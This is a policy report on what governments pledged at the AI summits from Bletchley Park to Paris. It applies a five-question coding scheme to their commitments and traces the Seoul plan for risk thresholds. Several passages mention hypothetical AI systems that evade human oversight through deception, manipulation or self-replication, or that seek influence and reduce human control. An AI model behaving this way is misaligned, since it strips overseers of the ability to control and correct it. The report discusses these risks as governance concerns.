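# What governments pledged on AI from Bletchley Park to Paris, and the units they used

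## How to tell what a government has promised

Since November 2023, governments have held four large summits on artificial intelligence (AI), each of which produced a joint text. The first, at Bletchley Park in England, was about the safety of "frontier AI", the summits' name for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of the day. Later summits also covered innovation, access, jobs and energy. Over the same years, many of the same governments published national AI strategies, and some wrote rules for AI into domestic law. All of these documents contain promises, but some promises are much easier than others to check years later.

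| Place | Date | Host | Joint text | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom as co-chair | Seoul Declaration, with an annexed Statement of Intent (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU |
| | | | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU |
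| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| New Delhi | February 2026 (text of 19 February) | India | New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development |

These counts come from official copies of the texts: *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on the British government's website, the Seoul texts reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Paris statement from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) and the New Delhi text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The membership has changed as well as grown. China is missing only from the two Seoul lists, and the United States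 and the United Kingdom are missing only from the Paris list.

### What a declaration binds a state to

Each of these texts is a political declaration, meaning a joint statement that governments endorse without taking on obligations under international law. A government that ignores one has still gone back on its word and may annoy its partners.

The Bletchley and Seoul texts do not state their legal status, so a reader has to infer it from what the parties seem to have intended. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, list the usual signs that states mean to bind themselves: the language of obligation, signature and ratification, a clause on entry into force, registration with the United Nations, and a title such as "Convention". They add that lawyers presume a significant agreement between states to be binding unless the parties indicate otherwise, which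 is why the missing signs matter. The summit texts have none of these signs apart from some loose talk of signing, and none of the six uses the treaty verb "shall".

The two later summits left direct evidence of their statements' legal status. Before Paris, the European Commission told member states that the summit's statements would take the form of a "non-binding instrument", as the Council of the European Union recorded in *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). In their conclusion, the participants in New Delhi wrote of "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles".

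The United States treats such texts the same way. Under its federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, a document that the parties meant to carry only political or moral weight is not an international agreement. The regulations give the example of the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 accord between the Western and Soviet blocs on security and cooperation in Europe. *Non-Legally Binding Exchanges and Instruments*, a US submission to the UN's International Law Commission, described these instruments as a routine tool of US diplomacy and named flexibility as a principal benefit.

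The practical difference is what a state can do when another breaks its promise. Under a treaty, as Abbott and colleagues explain, it can make a legal claim, use legal procedures and seek legal remedies. Under a non-binding text, it can argue that the other side ought to behave differently and apply political pressure. If one Bletchley country stopped cooperating on frontier safety, another could complain in a speech or hold back its own cooperation, but it could not bring a legal case based on the Declaration.

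Non-binding pledges still have some force. The Congressional Research Service notes in *International Law and Agreements* that non-binding instruments may carry "significant moral and political incentives for compliance". Governments also treat the wording of drafts as if it matters. EU delegations discussed drafts of the Paris statement at three meetings in January 2025 and then voted on the final version. Italy voted yes but recorded a reservation, which the Council of the European Union printed in *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The reservation was about missing details rather than legal force. Italy would decide later whether to join the planned "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", because "there are not enough details about it available to date".

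### Why a promise needs a unit

A unit of commitment is what a government's promise is measured by, such as money, institutes, reports, computing power or a risk threshold. It lets an outsider tell whether the government kept the promise. A non-binding declaration can have such a unit even when a binding treaty does not.

A common measure matters most under pledge-and-review, in which each state sets its own promise and all states then examine the results. The standard example is the 2015 Paris climate agreement, which is separate from the Paris AI summit. Each party writes its own climate pledge and submits a new one every five years. The parties report their emissions and, also every five years, jointly assess their collective progress. No outside authority sets the size of a pledge, so the pressure on a state has to come from comparing its pledge with its own earlier ones and with those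 of other states. That comparison requires a common measure. If one government pledges to cut emissions from a past year's level and another pledges to cut emissions per unit of economic output, an analyst with figures for both economies can still convert both pledges into tonnes of carbon dioxide. Two promises to "promote" something can't be converted this way, so nobody can tell which is larger, and neither government can be shown to have failed.

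A unit makes a promise checkable, but not necessarily demanding. Abbott and colleagues illustrate this with road signs. If drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less than usual, a sign reading "drive slowly" will slow them down more than a speed limit of 55. Similarly, a government can promise to open one institute that it has already built and paid for, which is easy to check but changes nothing.

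### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues use three dimensions to give political scientists and lawyers a shared way of describing how law-like an international arrangement is. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the states concerned, so that others may judge their conduct by the procedures and arguments of international law. Precision means that the rule unambiguously defines what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that states have authorized third parties, such as courts or agencies, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

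Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was legally binding, but most of its commitments only urged action in general terms. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added detailed, binding rules on the same problem and still delegated little authority. The Helsinki Final Act was moderately precise but not legally binding. Abbott and colleagues rate the G7 group of rich democracies low on all three dimensions.

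The AI summit texts all rank at the bottom of the obligation scale. The Helsinki Final Act and the Group of Seven also rank there and differ mainly in precision, so precision is also a useful way to distinguish one summit text from another.

Vague wording does less harm in domestic law than in agreements between states. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade" without defining the phrase, but courts and agencies have clarified its meaning through precedent built up over many cases. Agreements between states seldom have a court to interpret them, so the governments that made a vague promise usually interpret it themselves. Abbott and colleagues observe that many treaty provisions are so general "that one cannot meaningfully assess compliance", and they think this is more often deliberate than the result of bad drafting.

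### Five questions to put to a promise

The coding rule based on these ideas consists of five yes-or-no questions and can be applied to any declaration, strategy or statute. It covers only commitments, which are sentences in which a government says it will do something, so the first step is to exclude descriptions of the world and praise for other people's work.

1. **Is there an actor?** A named government or ministry passes, and so does a "we" with a list of signatories. "All relevant actors" fails.
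2. **Is there a verb of action?** "Fund", "publish", "build" and "test" pass. "Recognize", "note", "welcome" and "affirm" fail, because a government has done everything they require by endorsing the text.
3. **Is there a quantity or a named deliverable?** A deliverable is a named thing that will either exist or not, such as a report, a meeting or an institute. A promise never to do some named thing also passes, since one breach would settle the matter.
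4. **Is there a date?** A year is enough, and so is a fixed event such as the next summit. "As soon as possible" fails.
5. **Does anyone check?** An auditor, a court, a scientific panel or a required public report will do, provided the document or the arrangement around it identifies the checker.

A commitment with no quantity, no named deliverable and no date is a qualitative intention, however forceful its verb. The questions about actor, quantity and date measure precision. The question about a checker tests for a weak version of delegation. Abbott and colleagues reserve that term for third parties with real authority over the rule, but here the answer is yes even if an auditor only publishes a finding. The five questions leave out legal obligation because it usually applies to a whole document, so a reader can note it once at the top.

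The third question matters most for comparing governments, and the answers to it fall into a small number of kinds.

| Kind of unit | Invented example | What an outsider would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Intention (no unit) | "We will encourage responsible AI." | Nothing definite |
| Meeting or report | "We will publish a review of AI risks by June." | The document, and the day it came out |
| Institute | "We will open an AI safety institute next year." | A body with staff and a budget |
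| Money | "We will spend $50 million on AI research over three years." | Budget lines and actual payments |
| Computing power | "We will build a public supercomputer with 10,000 AI chips." | Working hardware |
| Risk threshold | "We will require extra safeguards for any model that passes a set score on a test of hazardous biology." | The fixed point, and what happened to models beyond it |
| Categorical pledge | "We will never let AI decide an asylum claim." | A single breach |

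A pledged sum of money can be less firm than it looks, because it may cover one year or ten, include funds that a parliament approved long before, or mix public spending with what companies say they will invest. A large computing figure can describe either a purchase or a risk threshold. A government may promise to buy computing power, as in the table, or may set the amount of training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model, at which a safeguard applies. Categorical pledges are clearly worded but hard to check, because an outsider has to show that something never happened.

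### Two promises, worked through

Suppose one government promises to "cut emissions 40% below the 1990 level by 2030" and another to "promote trustworthy AI". Both sentences are invented.

The climate promise has an actor (the government making it), an action verb ("cut"), a quantity with a baseline, and a date. If the country emitted 500 million tonnes in 1990, its ceiling for 2030 is 500 × (1 − 0.40) = 300 million tonnes. If it emits 310 million that year, it has cut emissions by 190 ÷ 500, or 38%, and missed its target by 10 million tonnes. Everyone can see that it failed and that it came close. The sentence doesn't specify who checks the result, so the answer to the fifth question is yes if the government made the promise under a treaty with a reporting system, and no if a minister made it in a speech.

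The AI promise has an actor too. "Promote" barely counts as a verb of action, since a government that did nothing would not be promoting anything. The answer to every remaining question is no. A government that spent a billion dollars on testing models and one that printed a leaflet could both truthfully report that they had kept the promise.

A small rewrite fixes most of this: "spend $20 million on testing AI models by the end of 2027, with a published report from the national auditor". The answer to all five questions is now yes. But the new promise counts spending, and a government could spend every dollar without making any model more trustworthy. Climate policy aims to reduce emissions, which can be measured, but trustworthiness has no agreed measure, so AI promises with units tend to count what governments put in.

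### Where two readers might disagree

Abbott and colleagues warn that ranking wordings by precision is difficult "except in a gross sense", and they mention an earlier scholar who scored treaties on a four-point scale of concreteness without describing the points. Yes-or-no questions avoid some of that difficulty but still leave plenty of room for argument.

Hedges cause the most difficulty. The Bletchley Declaration uses "as appropriate" three times, "where appropriate" twice, and refers twice to "national circumstances". Similarly, in the UN climate convention of the 1990s, states promised to act on greenhouse gases after considering their "specific national and regional development priorities, objectives, and circumstances". A strict coder would say that such a phrase cancels the promise, because the state decides for itself whether action is appropriate, while a lenient coder would call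 it a promise with a condition. The sensible test is which part of the promise the hedge qualifies. When the Bletchley countries resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, the hedge qualified the verb "act". No outsider could ever show that inaction broke the promise, so "act" should fail the second question. When the same countries spoke of involving "a broad range of partners as appropriate", the hedge qualified only the choice of partners, not whether to involve them.

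Weak verbs raise a similar problem. Ministers at Seoul wrote that they "plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate". A plan to share is weaker than a promise to share but stronger than a recognition that sharing would be good. It seems fairest to accept "plan to", "intend to" and "resolve to" when an action follows them, and to note the weaker wording. Otherwise the second question would exclude nearly everything diplomats write, including sentences with a real deliverable.

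What a coder records as a government's promise can depend on which copy of a statement they read. The English text of the Paris statement from the Prime Minister of Canada attributes the launch of the AI platform, over which Italy hesitated, to unnamed "founding members". The French version from the Élysée, the French president's office, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists nine in a footnote: Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India. A coder with only the Canadian copy would record no identifiable actor, while one with the French copy would record nine and know that most of the countries on the Paris list had made no commitment on the platform.

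Coders also have to decide where one promise ends and the next begins. "Identify, understand and as appropriate act" could be one promise or three, and a coder who splits such strings will count twice as many promises in a text full of them. Totals are more consistent when coders count one promise for each verb that has its own object. Under that rule, the Bletchley phrase is a single promise with a doubtful third part.

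## Bletchley Park, November 2023: a shared description of risk

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The countries represented agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. Its ten paragraphs contain only one number, the year 2024.

### What the countries recognized

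The first four paragraphs contain no undertakings. In them the countries "affirm" that AI should be safe, "welcome" existing efforts and "recognise" a unique moment to act. All three verbs fail the second question of the coding rule. The third paragraph lists present-day concerns such as bias, privacy and human oversight, in what Fortune (2023) called "broad strokes". The countries agreed that all this "needs to be addressed" but did not say by whom.

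The best-known sentence of the Bletchley Declaration, in its fourth paragraph, says that frontier AI has the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The same paragraph names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. That is a strong description for 28 governments to endorse, and critics can quote it back at any of them that later dismisses the risk. But the countries did not estimate how likely the harm was, or say what a model would have to be able to do before they would step in.

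Similarly, the countries defined frontier AI by comparison with "today's most advanced models" but chose no benchmark or amount of training compute for making that comparison. They could have followed the example of the US government, which had put a computing figure into a reporting rule days earlier.

### Four resolutions and an agenda

The pledges start in the fifth paragraph. The countries resolved to work together "in an inclusive manner" to ensure that AI is human-centric, trustworthy, responsible and safe, but outsiders would have no way to show that a government had failed to do this.

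In the same paragraph they resolved to intensify, sustain and broaden their cooperation on frontier risks. "Broaden" is almost countable, and the list of signatories grew by one when New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. Its technology minister, Judith Collins, called the Declaration "an important international agreement" in the New Zealand government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*. The Declaration did not require her government to pass a law or spend money to join.

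The third resolution was to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The network would include existing collaborations as well as new ones, so it had arguably begun before the countries endorsed the text. It had no identifiable completion date either, which made it hard to treat as a deliverable. Finally, the countries resolved to sustain a global dialogue and to continue research on frontier safety, which many of them were already doing.

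All four resolutions refer to "existing international fora", meaning bodies such as the UN. The countries did not agree to set up a new organization, which would have needed staff and a budget and might have checked on them.

The countries set out a two-item agenda between the second and third resolutions. The first item is to identify risks of shared concern and build a shared scientific understanding of them. The second is to build "respective risk-based policies across our countries", so each country writes its own. They would collaborate on these policies "as appropriate", while recognizing that "our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

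The first of those hedges makes the collaboration optional, and the second lets the content of the policies vary by country. Each country therefore promises only to have, at some point, some policy that takes account of risk. A country with a strict licensing law and a country with a page of voluntary guidance would both have kept that promise. The fifth paragraph also leaves each country free to measure risk on its own scale, because it suggests that countries could classify risks "where appropriate", again according to national circumstances.

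The Declaration ends with the sentence "We look forward to meeting again in 2024." This is a weakly worded promise, but it is the only one in the text with a date. The Seoul summit in May 2024 fulfilled it. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), France was to host the next in-person summit "a year from now", but the Paris summit took place fifteen months after Bletchley.

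*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* contains nine promises if each verb with its own object counts as one. Eight are qualitative intentions.

### Getting Washington and Beijing onto one list

The membership was the more unusual achievement. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, endorsed the text. China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology. Analysts quoted in Sim's *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation* saw a chance for China and the United States to put their differences aside. Henshall (2023), in *AI Safety Summit Puts U.S.-China Relations in the Spotlight*, also thought China's involvement was significant but was unsure whether the two countries would cooperate.

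Only part of the drafting history is public. In October 2023, Bloomberg journalists saw a draft that was circulating among attendees (Fortune, 2023). It warned that AI systems could "seek to increase their own influence" and "reduce human control" (The National, 2023). Neither phrase is in the final text, which refers instead to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and no longer describes a system that pursues influence for itself. The final text did keep the word "catastrophic". The press reports don't link the change to Beijing or Washington, and any government in the negotiation could have asked for it.

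A larger concession shows up in what the participants discussed and then postponed. The Chair's Summary is Britain's own account of the summit, and it includes a list of "more ambitious policies" for later meetings:

- Several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing.
- Participants agreed that common international safety standards were needed and that these "should be scientifically measurable".
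- Someone proposed "gates" that a model would have to pass before release, perhaps once it reached a certain capability threshold.
- Another suggestion was that governments could set standards for how often a model may "fail or surprise".

Most of these ideas include a unit of measurement or would need one. They would also have required the United States and China to accept a common standard, and possibly someone else's judgment on whether a model met it. The phrase about national circumstances let both avoid this. The signatories seem to have given up a shared measure so that more countries would sign, although the public record doesn't show who insisted on it.

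Whether this was a good bargain depends partly on what came next. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) lists several later steps by the United States and China: joint support for UN resolutions on AI, a round of talks between the governments, and an agreement to limit the use of AI in the control of nuclear weapons. The nuclear agreement is more specific than anything in the Declaration. Bletchley may have had little to do with it, but the Declaration's vagueness at least didn't prevent it.

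### Safety testing, with fewer governments

A smaller group went further on 2 November. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the outcome of a session between ten countries, the EU and ten companies. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Eighteen of the Bletchley countries were absent, including China, India, Brazil and every African signatory, and no Chinese company took part.

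The participants acknowledged that it was critical to assess new models rigorously "before and after they are deployed". Governments recognized that they had an "increasing role" in ensuring that external evaluators test frontier models developed in their countries. Since eight of the ten companies are American, most of this work fell to the US government. The tests "should" cover dangers to national security, public safety and society.

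The governments did not say how many tests there should be or what result would count as dangerous, and no one promised to hold back a model that failed. Their firmest language about the future is that they "plan" to put money into their own testing capacity, "depending on their circumstances", and to share results where they can do so safely. The statement assigns developers a responsibility for safety testing, but no company promised in it to hand over a model.

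The Chair's Summary, published the same day, describes the same deal in stronger terms. It says that countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the companies' next models before release, and that the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of those models. A coder who read only the testing statement would record a plan, while one who read only the Summary would record a promise with a fairly clear test of whether outsiders examined each company's next model before its release. The statement is probably the safer guide to what the whole group accepted, because it was the dedicated record of that session, though companies may well have offered more during it.

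Two more concrete measures accompanied these texts. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, one of two such bodies announced that week, with a first milestone of having an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation and others also announced an £80 million collaboration to support responsible AI in Africa. That pledge applied only to the partners, not to the other Bletchley countries.

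### The report that did appear

Another document, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), describes the summit's clearest deliverable. The countries agreed to support an independent report on what frontier AI could do and what risks it posed. Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to chair it and promised to provide the secretariat. Participating countries would supply representatives for an advisory panel. The report would summarize existing research without recommending policies and would come out "ahead of the next AI Safety Summit".

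They met that deadline with an interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), presented in time for the Seoul summit. The 30 countries that nominated panel members were the 28 from the Declaration plus Mexico and New Zealand, which had not yet joined the Declaration. At that point the UK government expected the final version by the end of 2024, but it came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit.

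| Edition | Date | Experts | Nominated the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| Second full report | February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |

The first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) was finished on 5 December 2024. OpenAI then released test results for a new model, o3, that were strong enough for Bengio to add a note about them at the front. The team later introduced shorter "Key Updates" because a single annual report was too slow (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). Two came out in 2025, on 15 October and 25 November.

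The United States dropped out in 2026, but China stayed. Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce had sat on the panel for the first two editions, but the list in the second full report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has no American government nominee. Bengio said that US officials had commented on earlier versions and declined to back the final one. The change is easy to miss because the report describes its backers as "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is still true if one counts the EU, the UN and the OECD. The summary on Bengio's website gives a separate figure of 29 nations (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, in *International AI Safety Report 2026*). In November 2025, the figure was still 30 countries (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*).

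The US withdrawal had little effect on the report's contents. Panel members gave only technical feedback, and their governments never had to endorse the findings. Researchers at American universities still wrote parts of the 2026 edition, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft were among its reviewers. The withdrawal is more serious diplomatically, because a shared description of risk was the main thing the Bletchley countries had agreed on. The United States, which has jurisdiction over most of the leading developers, no longer backs the report that keeps that description up to date.

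The report's 2026 edition is also narrower than the 2025 edition. It concentrates on risks at the frontier and no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement a new UN scientific panel with a wider remit. Bengio and Maria Ressa co-chair that panel, which released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

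In January 2025 the UK government promised to provide the secretariat until countries agreed on "a suitable long-term international home", but it set no date for the move. A year later its AI Security Institute was still providing the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec.

Britain delivered the promised report more than once. The other governments only had to nominate an expert each, and they could ignore whatever the experts found.

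### The undertakings, coded

The first seven rows come from the Declaration, and a semicolon separates two promises made in the same clause. The rest come from the documents published on 2 November.

| Undertaking | Actor | Verb of action | Quantity or deliverable | Date | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work together to ensure safe AI | 28 countries and the EU | Weak | No | No | No |
| Intensify and broaden cooperation on frontier risks | Same | Yes, except "as appropriate act" | No | No | No |
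| Support a research network | Same | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sustain a global dialogue; continue safety research | Same | Yes | No | No | No |
| Identify shared risks; build a shared understanding of them | Same | Yes | No | No | No |
| Build national risk-based policies | Same | Yes | No | No | No |
| Meet again | Same | Weak | A meeting | 2024 | No |
| Invest in public testing capability; share test results | 10 countries and the EU | Weak ("plan") | No | No | No |
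| Build an evaluation process | United Kingdom | Yes | The process | In time for models due in 2024 | No |
| Support responsible AI in Africa | United Kingdom, Canada, United States and partners | Yes | £80 million | No | No |
| Publish a state-of-the-science report | United Kingdom, with other countries' support | Yes | The report | Before the next summit | No |

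## Seoul, May 2024: the plan to define risk thresholds

The ministers' statement from the Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 comes closer than any other summit text to a shared unit for measuring danger. Ministers wrote of identifying risk thresholds, the points at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit.

### Three texts from governments

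On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the Statement of Intent. On the second, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Brazil and China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not endorse any of the Seoul texts. The UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that Chinese representatives attended in person and joined the second day's talks on safety.

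In most of the Declaration's nine paragraphs, the leaders affirm, recognize, support or call for things. The only action they said they "will" take is to include "a wide range of international stakeholders" in conversations about AI governance, and outsiders can't check whether they have done so because the Declaration doesn't specify how wide the range must be. The only date it gives is for their next meeting, in France, which they said they looked forward to.

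The Statement of Intent, which covers cooperation on the science of AI safety, uses even weaker verbs. The leaders express a "shared intent to take steps toward fostering common international scientific understanding", partly by "endeavoring to promote" compatible methods. The steps "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building evaluations together. The leaders also express an "ambition" to develop an international network, which the safety institutes later formed.

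The Ministerial Statement is the longest of the three, with parts on safety, innovation and inclusivity and a closing "Way forward". In the copy published by the Australian Government, ministers say they are "committed" to four things, which are widening access to AI resources for small firms and researchers, making more of those resources available, promoting AI education, and supporting advances in the technology. All four are in the parts on innovation and inclusivity. The part on safety instead uses the verbs "recognize", "acknowledge", "encourage", "plan" and "aim".

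The table codes the main undertakings. All of them have an identifiable actor.

| Text | Undertaking | Verb of action | Quantity or deliverable | Date | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Include many stakeholders in talks | Yes | No | No | No |
| Declaration | Meet again in France | Weak | A meeting | The Paris summit | No |
| Statement of Intent | Coordinate safety science and report progress | Weak ("intend") | No | No | No |
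| Statement of Intent | Develop an international network | Weak ("ambition") | Arguably, the network | No | No |
| Ministerial Statement | Share best practices and test data | Weak ("plan") | No | No | No |
| Ministerial Statement | Widen access to AI resources | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ministerial Statement | Advance future reports on AI risk | Yes ("resolve") | Reports, number unstated | No | No |
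| Ministerial Statement | Identify thresholds for severe risk | Weak ("plan to collaborate") | Proposals, as an "ambition" | Before the Paris summit, as an "ambition" | No |

### What ministers wrote about thresholds

Ministers first mention thresholds in paragraph 1.2, where they "acknowledge our role" in identifying them in partnership with companies, civil society, academia and the international community. Acknowledging a role fails the second question of the coding rule.

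Under the paragraph's definition, a model reaches the threshold when its risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". A model that could help an amateur make a chemical weapon might be over the threshold even if its developer had trained it to refuse and the released product were harmless, because the definition concerns the model's risks without safeguards. A model over the threshold needs safeguards but could still go on sale. Ministers did not define "severe" or "appropriate". They listed factors that an assessment "may include", such as the model's capabilities, foreseeable misuse, the setting in which people use it, and its reach. Two governments could choose different factors and disagree about the same model.

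In paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4, ministers named two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. One is the ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. Defining a threshold would require replacing "meaningfully" with a number, such as how much more often amateurs complete a laboratory task with the model than with an internet search alone.

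The other is a capability or propensity to evade human oversight, whether by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human permission. Including "propensity" means the description covers what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. This wording is blunter than the Bletchley Declaration's "unintended issues of control". The Bletchley countries had named cybersecurity as a special concern, but the Seoul ministers did not mention cyberattacks.

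A usable threshold needs something to measure and a level at which the measurement matters. Ministers had begun to work out what to measure but left the level for later. In paragraph W3, they say they "plan to collaborate with the private sector, civil society and academia" to identify thresholds and define dangerous capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

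In that sentence, ministers "plan" only to collaborate, so a single workshop would arguably have been enough. Having proposals ready by the Paris summit was an "ambition", so governments would not have broken a promise if they had none by then. Any proposals they did finish would only have been "for consideration".

No country, chair or secretariat had the job of writing the proposals either. In paragraph W2, just above, ministers looked forward to the final edition of the scientific report on AI safety by the same summit. That report had a chair and a secretariat, and it came out on time. A lenient coder would record a deliverable and a date for the threshold plan, but the strict reading, which records neither, seems better. The ministers described both as an "ambition", and these were the two things an outsider could have checked.

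### How the plan became a commitment

In its press release of the same day, the UK government made the plan sound firmer by presenting it as an agreement. It announced that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Ministers never applied the word "shared" to thresholds, and the partners they named in W3 are companies, civil society and academics rather than one another. Further down the release, officials returned to the more cautious wording and wrote that countries had "set the ambition of developing proposals".

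Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said countries "will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". Ministers had written "identify" rather than "set", which suggests that scientists could discover where the thresholds lie. Setting a threshold means deciding how much danger to accept, and scientists can't make that decision for a government.

The stronger version spread to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, which said the countries "have committed to developing shared risk thresholds". That summer, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, went further in its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which said that 27 countries and 16 companies had "committed to setting risk thresholds". By the following February, the OECD's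 *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) had gone back to "the ambition to identify thresholds".

Paragraph W3 gives grounds to accuse governments of little more than slow work for arriving in Paris without thresholds, though anyone who had read only the press coverage would conclude that governments had broken a promise.

### Consultation, survey and panel

The OECD took up the subject, although the ministers' text had not assigned it the task. Ten of the 27 countries, including India, Kenya and Singapore, were not OECD members. The OECD secretariat opened a public consultation on 26 July 2024 and extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October. The consultation drew 45 participants. Its six open questions included whether thresholds based on computing power were appropriate and what requirements should apply to systems that exceed a threshold.

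Most of the detail comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the consultation together with a survey of experts. Twenty-five participants in the consultation called training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 wanted any compute threshold to be used alongside other kinds of threshold. Three thought compute was enough by itself. Thirteen discussed thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm, but one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

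The survey ran from mid-September to mid-October. The researchers invited 379 people, 268 of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. About a quarter of those who gave their sector worked in the public sector, and about 61% of those who gave a location were in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. Respondents scored 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

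Schuett and colleagues asked about four kinds of threshold. They defined a risk threshold by the probability and severity of harm, which is narrower than the summits' use of the term. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate. A red line is a capability that nobody should accept, regardless of safeguards. A compute threshold depends on the amount of compute used in training.

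| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonized | 1.14 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
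| Companies alone should set them for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts cared more about whether thresholds could be verified than whether they were quantitative. Nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be quantitative, the largest neutral share for any statement. A threshold can be verifiable without containing a number. For example, an evaluator could test compliance with a rule that no model may copy itself to another computer without permission.

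They were less sure whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a system's release. Their answers averaged exactly zero, mainly because they distrusted current methods of estimating risk. Respondents from companies leaned slightly against using compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79).

The survey can't show that experts wanted thresholds at all. Schuett and colleagues never asked them directly, and concede that the questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable.

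That doubt came up when the researchers presented early results to an OECD expert group on 14 November 2024. Some participants thought thresholds made sense only where danger rises steeply past a certain value. Others wanted to separate the risk society will tolerate, which is a value judgement, from the risk a system poses, which researchers can try to measure. According to the OECD (2024) summary, one proposed project for 2025 would have looked for red lines that were technically achievable and politically feasible. Participants settled instead on writing scenarios of how AI might develop.

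The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, thought governments should act before the science was complete. *AI risk thresholds*, its recommendations for the Paris summit, proposed that governments agree on interim thresholds in words and turn them into numbers later. It suggested combining thresholds for a model's ability to help with biological synthesis, replicate itself and alter its own code with a ceiling on training compute. CFG pointed out that regulators in radiology and food safety already use expert consensus to set provisional limits where data are scarce.

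On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit, the OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute held a two-hour session outside Paris on thresholds. The speakers came from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office, the nuclear and aviation fields and several research groups. One of the two panels was called "Why (or why not) thresholds?", so whether to use thresholds at all was still open for debate when ministers had hoped to be considering proposals.

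The model for a precise threshold came from aviation, where the US regulator limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours. At that rate, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average. Some participants thought a similar figure for AI would be hard to set, because frontier systems have little accident history and can be used for almost anything. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people there began discussing thresholds.

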